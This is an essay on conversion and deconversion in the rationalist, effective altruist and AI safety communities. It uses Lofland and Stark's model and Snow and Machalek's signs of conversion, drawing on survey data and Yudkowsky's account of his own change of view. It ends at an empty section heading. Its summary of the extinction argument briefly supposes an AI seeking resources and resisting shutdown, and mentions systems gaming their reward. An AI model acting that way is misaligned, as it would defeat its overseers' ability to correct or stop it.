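# Conversion and Deconversion in AI Risk Communities

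## The AI risk communities and the sociology of joining and leaving

Sociologists of religion use "conversion" to mean giving up one ordered view of the world for another, and "deconversion" to mean losing or rejecting such a view. They learned much of what they know about both by studying how small religious groups gained and lost members from the 1960s onward. The same questions about joining and leaving apply to people who come to believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and to people who once believed it, or lived among believers, and then left. Some who come to believe it change their careers and most of their friends as a result. Most people in both groups have had some tie to the rationalist community, effective altruism or the professional field of AI safety, which overlap so much that outsiders often treat them as a single community.

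### The argument for AI extinction risk

AI companies openly aim to build systems that outdo people at nearly all mental work. Engineers train these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until their behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet reliably tell what aims the training has produced. If a capable system's aims differed somewhat from what its makers intended, it would still tend to seek resources and try to stay switched on, because both help with almost any aim. People might be unable to stop a system that plans better than they do, and the result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this way of thinking to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Every step is open to dispute, and believers disagree about how likely catastrophe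 is. Some think it nearly certain on the present course, while others put it at a few per cent and think that enough to act on.

### Rationalists

Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing as a genre, traces the rationalist community to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, spun off his own forum, LessWrong, in 2009. His long series of posts on how to think better, the Sequences, drew the community together. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan finds an implicit promise in those posts that people who learn this art can join a small elite that shapes the whole future of humanity. Brennan, a rationalist, adds that the promise is false.

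Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI, and wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction that the journalist Max Read describes as a gateway for many newcomers. Because Yudkowsky wrote the founding essays and did much to originate the argument about extinction, readers who came for one usually encountered the other.

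These communities have no membership lists. LessWrong's *Rationalist movement* quotes a 2016 definition by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who described the rationalist community as people who met through reading the site and tend to spend time together. Readers are easier to count than people who spend time together. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses to the reader survey of Alexander's own blog, Astral Codex Ten. LessWrong's 2023 census, run by Skyler, drew 558 responses, down from 3,083 in 2016. Most of the 2023 respondents knew the community mainly through reading. Of those who answered, 60% said they do not attend meetups, and 73% said physical contact with the community plays no part in their everyday lives.

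A minority live much closer to the centre, in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work, and Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and residencies. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and helped launch MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By its own figures, LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years. That growth probably reflects public interest in AI more than interest in joining a subculture.

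### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) took shape in Oxford around 2010, among philosophers who wanted people to give more and to choose charities based on evidence. Toby Ord and William MacAskill were the main organisers, and they drew on Peter Singer's arguments about global poverty. Members came to treat reducing the risk of human extinction as a priority alongside poverty and animal welfare, reasoning that extinction would also prevent the existence of all the generations that might have followed.

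The best current figures on the size of the effective altruism (EA) movement come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences, courses and an online forum. CEA sorts people into tiers by what they did in a year. For 2025 it counts about 58,000 people who at least explored the movement, 10,000 who engaged with it repeatedly and 4,900 who had begun to take substantial action; 2,943 people attended its main conferences. Each tier was 20 to 25% larger than in 2024, after two years of moderate decline. The largest figure should be treated with caution because it includes anyone who opened three pages of the movement's main website during the year, which some 40,000 people did. A fairer guess is that EA is a real part of life for between 5,000 and 10,000 people, at least among those whose activity CEA can see.

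Not all effective altruists put AI first. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 people, in which around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority and about the same share said so of global health and poverty. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than less engaged ones did, and engagement predicted people's priorities far better than demographics did. Any of three processes would produce the correlation between engagement and concern about AI. Deeper involvement may persuade people to prioritise AI, people already worried about AI may get more involved, or those who stay unpersuaded may drift away and stop answering surveys.

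Two of the movement's institutions, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed, according to the accounts of EV UK (2025). EV UK is a charity that shared offices with both in Oxford.

### The AI safety field

AI risk grew from a philosophical worry into a research field when technical people turned it into problems that a machine learning laboratory could work on. *Mind the Gap!* credits this change to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five such problems, including how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to supervise work that people cannot easily check. Policy and advocacy organisations followed.

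*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that came out of EA, attributes the field's growth partly to the rise of large language models and partly to deliberate recruiting and training. 80,000 Hours estimates that the full-time workforce grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese counted full-time posts organisation by organisation and found about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

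The figure of 1,100 counts people at AI safety organisations. As an academic researcher pointed out in the comments, it misses those who work on the same problems in university departments or companies without using the label. It also overcounts. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff belonged in the total, and the technical list includes one organisation, Apart Research, twice. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 former participants of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Unless almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, either 1,100 is too low or the two sources define an AI safety job differently. The order of magnitude still looks right. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that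 the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than McAleese counted working in the whole field a year earlier. Philanthropy pays for much of this training. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the funder's team for recruiting and developing talent gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly for AI-related work.

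The field shares people and money with both communities. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of respondents called themselves effective altruists and another 35% chose "sorta". Skyler had thought of AI safety as a line of work and was surprised by how many respondents wrote it in as another community they belonged to.

### Belief, membership and work

A person can believe in AI risk for years without belonging to a community. Bergal asked several people whose work she admires how they came to do it. Max had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that the process had to go well, but he had no idea that anyone was working on it. Adam thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but expected to be dead before anyone built it. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety and made most of his close friends there. He gained a community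 first, then a growing sense of urgency as language models improved, and finally a job.

Others joined the community before they came to believe in AI risk. Catherine joined Oxford's effective altruism group because she was interested in careers and charity, made friends who worried about AI, and argued with them a good deal before taking up the subject herself. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, writes that Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, joined more than a decade ago to research global public health and was "a bit skeptical" of the organisation's interest in AI risk.

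People can work in AI safety without believing that AI threatens extinction or belonging to the rationalist community. McAleese's total includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which mainly studies corporate power and AI's current harms. An official who drafts rules for general-purpose models may never have read LessWrong and may think extinction far-fetched. People who both hold the belief and belong to the community don't necessarily work in the field, either. Mike Blume lived in the first rationalist group house and learned to program there partly because he thought the future depended on it. Brennan reports that he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, and calls this a common path. Many rationalists who want a job in AI safety cannot get one.

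These distinctions matter even more when people leave. Someone may resign from a safety organisation and still be as frightened of AI as ever, or may stop believing in the risk but keep the same job, home and friends.

### What sociologists of conversion study

Researchers who study conversion ask who joins a group, through whom, and whether belief comes before or after membership. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*'s entry *Conversion*, by the sociologist James T. Richardson, distinguishes conversion from "recruitment", a term students of social movements prefer because it emphasizes participation more than belief. Early scholars assumed that people who joined unusual religions had something wrong with them and were converted by outside forces. Later fieldworkers mostly met people who compared alternatives, sometimes quite systematically, and negotiated what they would have to do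 and believe. The model that John Lofland and Rodney Stark published in 1965 has elements of both views, which helps explain why Richardson could call it the most cited in the history of the subject. Researchers who study disaffiliation, or leaving, ask which ties weakened, what alternatives the person had, and whether the person also stopped believing.

Small religious groups suited this research because sociologists could watch strangers become members, which is hard to do in a large church where most people grew up. The sociologists recorded patterns such as friendships with members, weakening older ties and long hours spent with the group. These patterns also occur in political parties, communes and protest movements, so scholars of those movements could borrow the methods. The popular theory that new religions "brainwash" recruits had already drawn on studies of political pressure in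 the re-education of Chinese citizens after the communist takeover, the treatment of American prisoners in the Korean War, and Stalin's purge trials.

Such a model consists of claims about the circumstances in which people change their beliefs and whom they associate with, and none of these claims requires a god, a scripture or a false belief. Researchers can therefore apply it to AI risk communities without assuming that they are religions, just as they can use epidemiologists' equations to describe how a rumour spreads without assuming that the rumour is a disease. People argue about whether belief in AI risk resembles religion, but that question depends on other evidence.

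### How much direct research exists

No published study seems to have tested a conversion model on people who came to believe in AI extinction risk. The closest work is a doctoral project in anthropology at the University of California, Los Angeles. UCLA's description of the project presents effective altruism as an attempt to transform philanthropy by converting individual donors, and lists the anthropology of conversion among its sources. However, the description is of planned research that focuses mainly on donors, with AI mentioned as one reason the movement's influence matters.

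Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but risked making everyone think alike. This is relevant to why members might find it hard to dissent, but the study examines how the community organises itself, not how individuals join or leave. There are also a few student dissertations on effective altruism.

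Most of the remaining evidence was gathered for other purposes, often by the movement's own organisations. CEA counts participants to see whether it has met its growth targets. Lightcone published its traffic figures in an appeal for donations. The most detailed data on how people entered the field come from a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people what had shaped their careers, partly to judge its own grants. Bergal reports that for 60% of respondents, the top four influences included a programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours, which is a grantee of Coefficient Giving and one of the influences respondents named most often, cites the same survey as evidence that recruitment works.

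The answers may still be true, and a funder has good reason to want to know what its money does. But the sample consisted of people already working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Testing a theory of conversion would also require students who went to the same reading group, liked the same people and then did something else. The sample also didn't include people who had left for good.

Insiders who do not evaluate grants provide a useful check. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community, and they answered candidly, though their circle is often hostile to outsiders. They included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child.

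## What counts as a conversion

Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) defines conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. A Catholic who becomes a Communist converts in this sense. So did the people the two sociologists studied on the American West Coast, who came to believe that a Korean preacher was the "Lord of the Second Advent" and that the world would return to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Christian writers had often also used the word for believers whose existing faith grew stronger, but Lofland and Stark thought this was very different and wanted another word for it.

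Much of what happens around AI risk is not conversion by this definition. A person who reads a technical paper and raises her estimate of the danger has revised a belief, but her other beliefs may not change. Someone who starts going to a rationalist meetup has joined a group. A banker who takes an operations job at a safety organisation has changed careers. A convert may do all three, but each can also happen without conversion.

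The sociologist Richard Travisano held in 1970 that a change of identity is a conversion only if it involves "complete disruption" (quoted in Snow and Machalek's *The Convert as a Social Type*, 1983). He called anything less "alternation", a milder, reversible change that doesn't reject the old identity. For example, a philosophy student who becomes a civil servant and later a parent sees herself differently each time, but she doesn't conclude that she was deluded as a student. Snow and Machalek object that Travisano gives no way to tell when a disruption is complete. Their objection is fair, but asking whether the person now thinks the old view was mistaken settles many cases.

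### Four signs in how converts talk

The sociologists Snow and Machalek wanted signs of conversion that a researcher could observe. Snow had spent a year and a half taking part in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chant and recruit, and had noticed that some members reasoned aloud quite differently from others. He and Machalek drew four signs of a convert from that difference.

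One is biographical reconstruction, in which converts retell their past in terms of the new view, usually making it look worse. A married couple who had thought they were happy said they now saw the barriers and illusions between them. Converts aren't lying when they drop some events, redefine others and occasionally invent a few, because they are judging the past by what they now believe is true.

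Converts also adopt a "master attribution scheme", a single explanation for everything. Before converting, they might have blamed a lost job on the economy, a bad boss or their own laziness, depending on the case. Afterwards, they assume they know the cause before looking into it. Nichiren Shoshu members traced their troubles to themselves, while converts to political movements more often shift the blame from themselves to the system.

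The third sign is a refusal to compare the new view with any other. A recruit remarked that the movement's recruiting was just like Christian witnessing. Accepting the comparison would have meant treating the movement as one of many, and a member of several years insisted that the two were different because hers was an act of mercy and Christian witnessing put pressure on people.

Finally, converts take on the convert's role in every setting. One member, who hoped to become a nationally ranked tennis player, reported that playing in two recent tournaments had felt like playing for world peace. Another member's parents found him more pleasant since he joined, but complained that he related nearly everything they said to karma or chanting.

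Membership is a poor substitute for these signs, though sociologists have often used it, probably because it is convenient. Members of the same group belong in different ways and vary widely in commitment. A. D. Nock pointed out in 1933 that many people who take part in a religion's rites keep their old way of life and treat the new worship as a useful supplement, which he called "adhesion". Snow and Machalek think membership may be necessary for conversion but is seldom sufficient. For AI risk, membership does not seem necessary, because a reader can take up the whole view from books and websites without meeting another believer.

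Declarations of belief are also imperfect evidence of conversion. Lofland and Stark met several people who professed the new faith but whom the core members thought insincere. They therefore classed people as verbal converts only if the core members accepted their sincerity, and as total converts if they also gave time, energy or money. That worked in a group of some twenty converts who knew one another well, but LessWrong has no equivalent core group to judge who is sincere.

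Snow and Machalek conclude that if converts reinterpret their past, their accounts are unreliable evidence of what converted them, and a study that relies only on those accounts cannot explain the conversion. McKinnon, a later writer on conversion stories, calls this a "fundamental conundrum" because such stories are the basic data for most sociological theories of conversion. The difficulty also applies to converts in AI risk communities, since Snow and Machalek expected to find the same kind of talk among converts to a political cause, a psychotherapy or an occupation.

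### Yudkowsky's account of his own change

Yudkowsky, who did much to originate the argument about AI risk, wrote an unusually detailed account of changing his own mind about it. In a series of autobiographical posts from September 2008, now on LessWrong, he described how he had once wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that he grew up on the side of scientists and engineers, against the kind of people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which smarter-than-human minds transform the future, and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he assumed a superintelligence would also be supremely moral.

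By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has the same value, so that possibility adds the same amount to every plan's expected value and can't affect which plan is best. Only the possibility that life has a meaning can guide action. Humans have failed to discover that meaning, so he concluded that they should build something clever enough to find it. He now thinks the argument has many flaws, including the assumption that any mind that worked out what is right would feel bound to do it.

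Yudkowsky's doubts came in stages. In 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, he first noticed that the whole species might die, and concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. By 2001 he was working on how to give an AI good aims, but only as a contingency plan. He explains in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that treating the work this way let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, while still planning to start coding as soon as there was money.

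Yudkowsky broke with his earlier view in 2002, prompted by a science fiction story he never finished. He had imagined a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without any thought. Comparing it with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general notion of an optimisation process, which steers the world towards some outcome, whatever that outcome is. An AI with the wrong target would therefore hit the wrong target. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes his realisation that his own 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into idle computers and stored energy, and wiped out humanity in the process. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he gave up his plan to start building and resolved to admit that he didn't yet know how.

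These posts clearly show biographical reconstruction. Yudkowsky refers to his earlier selves in the third person, with dates attached ("Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001"), and reports the thought "I've been a fool". But he is more careful than the converts whom Snow and Machalek quote. He warns that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, and that people who were there have already corrected him once. His caution seems justified, because he dates the final realisation to late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, dates it to 2003. He also doesn't reject his old self entirely. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he counts it as a gain that one of his youthful errors led him to study neuroscience and psychology, and he still thinks technophiles are more or less right about the costs of regulation.

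Another reason to read the story warily is that Yudkowsky was teaching his readers that it is better to admit one huge mistake than many small ones, and a story in which "everything fell into place at once" illustrates that lesson well. By his own dates, though, the change took about five years.

The single explanation for everything is partly present. He came to explain evolution, intelligence and the danger of AI all in terms of optimisation, and he blames his past errors mainly on not holding his own reasoning to a high enough standard. Nichiren Shoshu members similarly learned to blame themselves. But they used karma to explain whatever happened to them, and he doesn't use either idea that broadly.

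He uses analogies freely. He compares the rethinking he should have done to what a religious adult must do on noticing that God doesn't exist, and his old faith in the future to a teenager's neglect of seat belts. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Phil Goetz likened the case for safe AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief worthwhile. Nick Tarleton replied that the wager fails partly because nothing makes Christianity much likelier than a religion that saves only non-Christians, and that the case for safe AI doesn't share this fault. Tarleton gave a reason that Goetz could dispute. If researchers counted every such reply as a convert's refusal to compare, anyone who defended the view would seem to be a convert.

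Yudkowsky took on the convert's role in 1996, when he was an enthusiast. He had already devoted his life to superintelligence when fear changed what he did about it. There is still a good case that the 2002 change was a conversion by Lofland and Stark's definition, because he came to reject an assumption that had guided his plans since childhood. The case is less clear than the dramatic posts make it seem, since he kept his atheism, his trust in science and his belief that intelligence matters more than anything else in shaping the future.

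### Four constructed cases

Suppose a forecaster reads some new test results and raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 1% to 10%. This is a large update. Her odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:9, so she must think the results are eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. But if she keeps her job and her friends and explains her life as she did before, she has only revised a belief. She might later decide that a 10% chance of extinction demands a different life, and she could then count as a convert even though her estimate hadn't changed.

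A student gives up a place at medical school, moves to Berkeley, trains in machine learning and makes new friends there. These changes alone don't make her a convert, but she has converted if she also thinks her old plan for decades of medical practice and a long retirement rested on a mistake. If she also describes her school years as sleepwalking and steers every call with her parents towards AI, she shows Snow and Machalek's signs of conversion as well, and her work makes her a total convert. Another student could make the same changes for the salary without converting.

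An engineer who joins an AI laboratory might within six months talk about "alignment" and joke about his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, but still plan his pension as before. This is Nock's adhesion. It becomes alternation if he starts to think of himself as a safety person without thinking that he used to be wrong. Snow and Machalek's signs of conversion concern how people reason, so his new vocabulary would not qualify, but a careless survey of laboratory staff would probably count him as a convert.

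The sociologists disagree about the fourth case, in which a man who has worried about AI since childhood finds a reading group and, within a year, has made his friends and found his job through it. Adam, whom Bergal interviewed, came close to this. Lofland and Stark would not call the man's change a conversion, because he didn't give up any view. Snow and Machalek would, provided that a belief once peripheral to his life now governs all of it, and they also count a lapsed believer's return as conversion. The narrower usage works better for AI risk, because the wider one would record a change in his friends and work as a change in what he believes, though Snow and Machalek are right that his life has changed far more than the forecaster's.

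### Whether the word fits

The case for speaking of conversion to AI risk has four premises:

1. To convert is to give up one ordered view of the world for another.
2. An ordered view of the world need not be religious.
3. For some people, belief in AI extinction risk is the core of such a view. It tells them what matters most in this century, how much time is left and how they ought to spend it.
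4. Some of those people used to hold a different ordered view and now reject it.

The argument shows only that some people convert to AI risk. Its first two premises are matters of definition. A reader may prefer to reserve the word "conversion" for religion, but Lofland and Stark included Communism as an example of it.

One objection is that belief in AI risk comes in degrees, with people holding it at 2%, 20% or 90% and moving up and down, whereas conversion implies crossing a threshold. The reply is that plans change more abruptly than probabilities. Yudkowsky kept the same strategy for some time while his estimate gradually rose, then abandoned it all at once. The word therefore fits people whose plans and picture of the future changed, but not the many who moved a few points and carried on as before.

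Critics can also say that the belief is an empirical claim about machines, like a claim about asteroids, so a person who accepts it has learned something or made a mistake rather than converted. But a view can make claims that evidence bears on and also organise a person's life. Lofland and Stark's converts believed a prediction that could be checked in 1967, and Communists made predictions about capitalism. The objection does show that calling someone a convert leaves open how they came to the belief, since good evidence may lead someone to give up one such view for another.

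The hardest objection to answer about the word "conversion" is that accepting AI risk need not displace a scientific outlook. Most people who accept it already believed in physics, evolution and careful reasoning, and still do. Yudkowsky called his own awakening a naturalistic one. A defender of the word can reply that methods of reasoning are only part of a worldview, and that someone who no longer expects to grow old has lost a large part of the rest. That is true of some believers, but others keep their old picture of the world and add one serious danger to it, so "persuaded" describes them more accurately.

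### Whether AI risk is still an obscure view

Lofland and Stark built their model to explain why people adopt an "obscure" and socially "devalued" view, and they left open whether it applied to moves between widely held views. Concern about AI risk was once obscure and devalued. When Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, some circles worried about superintelligence, while others ignored the subject or thought it was science fiction.

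Researchers' opinions have since become much easier to document. The usual reference point is still a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which means a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the same survey put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction, so the imaginary forecaster's 10% would not be unusual among them.

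These figures are three years old, and the newer ones don't come from random samples. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the speakers began, but people who attend such events are likely to be worried already. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists estimates that individual researchers have stated. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are too few to show what the profession thinks, but they do show that people with respected careers in AI will say such things in public.

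Most Americans now worry about AI causing human extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, and two weeks later Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Answering a poll also doesn't commit anyone to anything, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped.

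The trend in concern about AI ending humanity looks more like ordinary political opinion than like conversion, because too many liberals became concerned for most of them to have joined reading groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

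The claim that AI might kill everyone is therefore no longer obscure and has lost much of its stigma. Near-certainty of doom is still a minority view, even among AI researchers. Few people rebuild their lives around the danger; McAleese counted only about 1,100 people working in AI safety in 2025. Lofland and Stark's model fits those few better than the worried majority. It should also fit people who joined in 2005 better than people who join now, because the friends and relatives of a newcomer in 2026 may already partly agree, even if they are outside the movement.

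## The Lofland–Stark model and its tests

In 1959 a Korean missionary settled in a university town in the Pacific Northwest and began recruiting for Sun Myung Moon, the preacher whose American followers Lofland and Stark would study. Moon's movement later became famous as the Unification Church, but hardly any Americans had heard of it then. The missionary won five committed converts in two years. Local clergymen objected, especially after two women left their husbands and children, and in December 1960 the group moved to a large city on the West Coast. Four years later it had more than 150 adherents. Lofland and Stark gave everyone false names, calling Moon "Mr. Chang" and the missionary "Miss Lee".

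Lofland took part in the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 for his doctoral research, and followed it less closely for another year. He and Stark also drew on interviews with the converts' families, workmates and neighbours, and with people who had shown some interest but did not join. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on 15 of them. Most converts were white Protestants under 35, many from small towns. They typically lived together, worked at menial jobs, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their spare time looking for recruits.

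Lofland and Stark did not think frustration alone could explain why people joined the group, since many people with the right background met it and never joined. Their model has seven conditions. Three concern the person before any contact with the group, and four concern the encounter itself.

### Before contact

The converts had long felt that their lives fell short of what they wanted. Lofland and Stark call this "tension" and define it by how people saw their lives, not by their actual circumstances. Elmer, a plywood factory worker, thought of himself as an intellectual and an inventor. He had failed at two colleges, collected a large library although he could barely read, and begun gathering parts to build a tiny helicopter for herding cattle. Other converts wanted money, a happier marriage or an important role in God's plans. Many people have such troubles, but Lofland and Stark suggest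 that the converts felt theirs more acutely and for longer.

Unhappy people can explain their troubles in psychiatric terms, as caused by the mind; in political terms, as caused by the structure of society; or in religious terms, as caused by an unseen realm. The model makes a religious view of problems a condition of conversion because all the converts had one and knew surprisingly little about the alternatives. A rival explanation could hinder conversion. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, and never decided which account of his problems to accept.

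The converts had found conventional churches lifeless and had become seekers, actively looking for a religion that would make sense of their discontent, whereas other people who think in religious terms can be content with the church they grew up in. One convert had attended a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening. Seekers didn't need to hold beliefs close to the group's doctrine, but they shared two broad ideas, that spirits intervene in the world and that everyone is on earth for a purpose. Most had expected a vaguely defined New Age to arrive gradually and began to expect a sudden end only when they converted.

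### The encounter

Converts met the group at a turning point, when an old course of action had ended or failed. Merwin, a friend of Elmer's, had dropped out of university and then bought a large house to let to students. The city condemned it and he went bankrupt. Other converts had recently moved, failed an examination or finished school. With their old obligations gone, they had a reason and the freedom to do something different.

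They also formed an affective bond with a member, often before they accepted the member's beliefs. Lester, a graduate student in linguistics, became strongly attached to Miss Lee while he still had intellectual objections to her teaching. Weeks after turning his life over to her, he told an observer that she kept answering his questions and that he was beginning to "close the holes". The message also spread through existing friendships. Miss Lee first won over Bertha, who was close to her neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice. Alice was married to Merwin, who worked with Elmer. Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

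Friends and relatives outside the group could stop a conversion if they were close enough to notice it, but most converts had nobody like that nearby. A German immigrant was strongly attached to his mother, but she lived in Germany, and he wrote to her about his new faith only months after accepting it. She then disowned him. A newly married student, who was less isolated, had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee and begun to accept their teaching, but his wife tried to believe it and couldn't. One night before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true.

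These six conditions are enough to make someone a verbal convert. Becoming a total convert also takes intensive interaction, by which Lofland and Stark mean daily or even hourly access to people who are already committed. The first five converts professed the faith for many months but did not give their lives to it until Miss Lee moved into the house Merwin shared with Alice, a few dozen yards from Bertha and Minnie Mae. Members could then interpret each day's events together as moves in a war between good and evil spirits, and anyone who began to doubt had a steadier believer nearby.

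### How the conditions combine

Lofland and Stark call their model "value-added", a term they took from the sociologist Neil Smelser. It comes from manufacturing, where each stage works on what earlier stages have produced. A car body, for example, can't be painted until the steel has been pressed. The timing is looser in conversion, because a condition may exist long before it matters. Merwin and Elmer were friends before they met Miss Lee, but their friendship began to matter for conversion only when one of them took up her teaching.

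The model claims that total conversion requires all seven conditions and that anyone who meets all seven converts. A single convert who lacked one of the conditions would show that it isn't necessary, and a single person who met all seven without converting would show that together they aren't sufficient.

Such a funnel can produce very few converts even when each condition is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group meets 1,000 people, each condition holds for half of them, and the conditions are independent of one another. Then 500 people feel enough tension, 250 of those also think in religious terms, and 125 of those are also seekers. The other four conditions reduce this to 1,000 × (1/2)⁷, or about 8 total converts. About 8 more people meet every condition except intensive interaction and remain verbal converts.

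In practice, the conditions occur in clusters. A religious seeker must already think in religious terms, and according to the model, tension started his search. Moving to a strange town is a turning point that also separates a person from old friends. Suppose the same 500 people meet all three conditions that precede contact, and turning points and weak outside ties always occur together. That leaves 250 people, and halving twice more, for the bond and the intensive interaction, leaves about 63 converts. This is eight times as many as before, though each condition is just as common.

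Dependence between the conditions can also reduce the number of people who meet all of them. Elmer couldn't speak to people above a whisper, and a man that withdrawn may have plenty of tension but find it hard to befriend a missionary. A correct calculation would multiply together the share of people who meet each condition among those who met the earlier ones, but Lofland and Stark didn't measure those shares.

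All 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information met all seven conditions. This is weaker support for the model than it may seem, because they built the model from the same people. The sample is also small. If one convert in six lacked at least one condition, a random sample of 15 would still contain no exceptions about 6% of the time.

### The test on Nichiren Shoshu

Snow's year and a half with Nichiren Shoshu of America let him test the model on a much larger movement, which claimed over 200,000 American adherents. It too hoped to transform the world by recruiting as many people as possible, but its members did not live communally, and its leaders worked hard to make it respectable. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) combined Snow's observations and interviews with 504 testimonies drawn at random from the movement's newspaper. In 330 of these,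 members gave enough detail to show how they had joined and how they had dealt with their problems beforehand.

The model's claims about friendship and intensive interaction were well supported. Of the 330 members, 58% had been recruited by friends and 24% by relatives. Strangers had recruited the other 18% on the street, and Snow's observations suggested that these people converted only if they then formed a bond with someone in the local group. The member who recruited a newcomer was usually responsible for visiting them, answering their questions, helping them chant and coaxing them to meetings, which took place four evenings a week. Leaders warned that a new member who lost this contact would probably leave.

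The data gave little support to the religious conditions. Only 22% of the 330 had looked to religion or the occult before they joined, while 35% had turned to such things as drugs, diet or exercise. One woman had thought of herself as a political revolutionary. Snow and Phillips cited the 22% figure as evidence against both the religious way of framing problems and seekership.

That figure may be somewhat low. Snow and Phillips put people who called themselves hippies or drifters in a separate "mixed" category, which held 21% of the sample, and some of them had probably dabbled in religion. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, also thought that Snow and Phillips's measures were unlikely to detect existing sympathy for the movement's ideas. Still, even if every hippie had been a seeker, more than half of the converts would not have been.

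Turning points were harder to judge. About 72% of the members mentioned an event such as losing a job, divorcing or dropping out of school. Snow and Phillips reach 93% by adding the hippies and drifters, which is correct only if none of them had also mentioned such an event. But members seldom called these events turning points. They reserved the term for moments of stronger faith, usually after they had joined. One woman said hers came at a convention, when the movement's president waved at her from five seats away.

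Members did not have to break with outsiders either, and some got on better with them. One woman stopped blaming her roommate for their quarrels after chanting convinced her that the faults were her own. Leaders encouraged members to look after their friendships, since any friend might join. Snow and Phillips also count against the model the 82% who had joined through friendships and family ties formed outside the movement. That part of their argument fails, because the model's condition about outside ties concerns friends who are not members and might object. A friend who is already a member draws a person in, and most of Lofland and Stark's own converts also joined through such friends.

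### The missing control group

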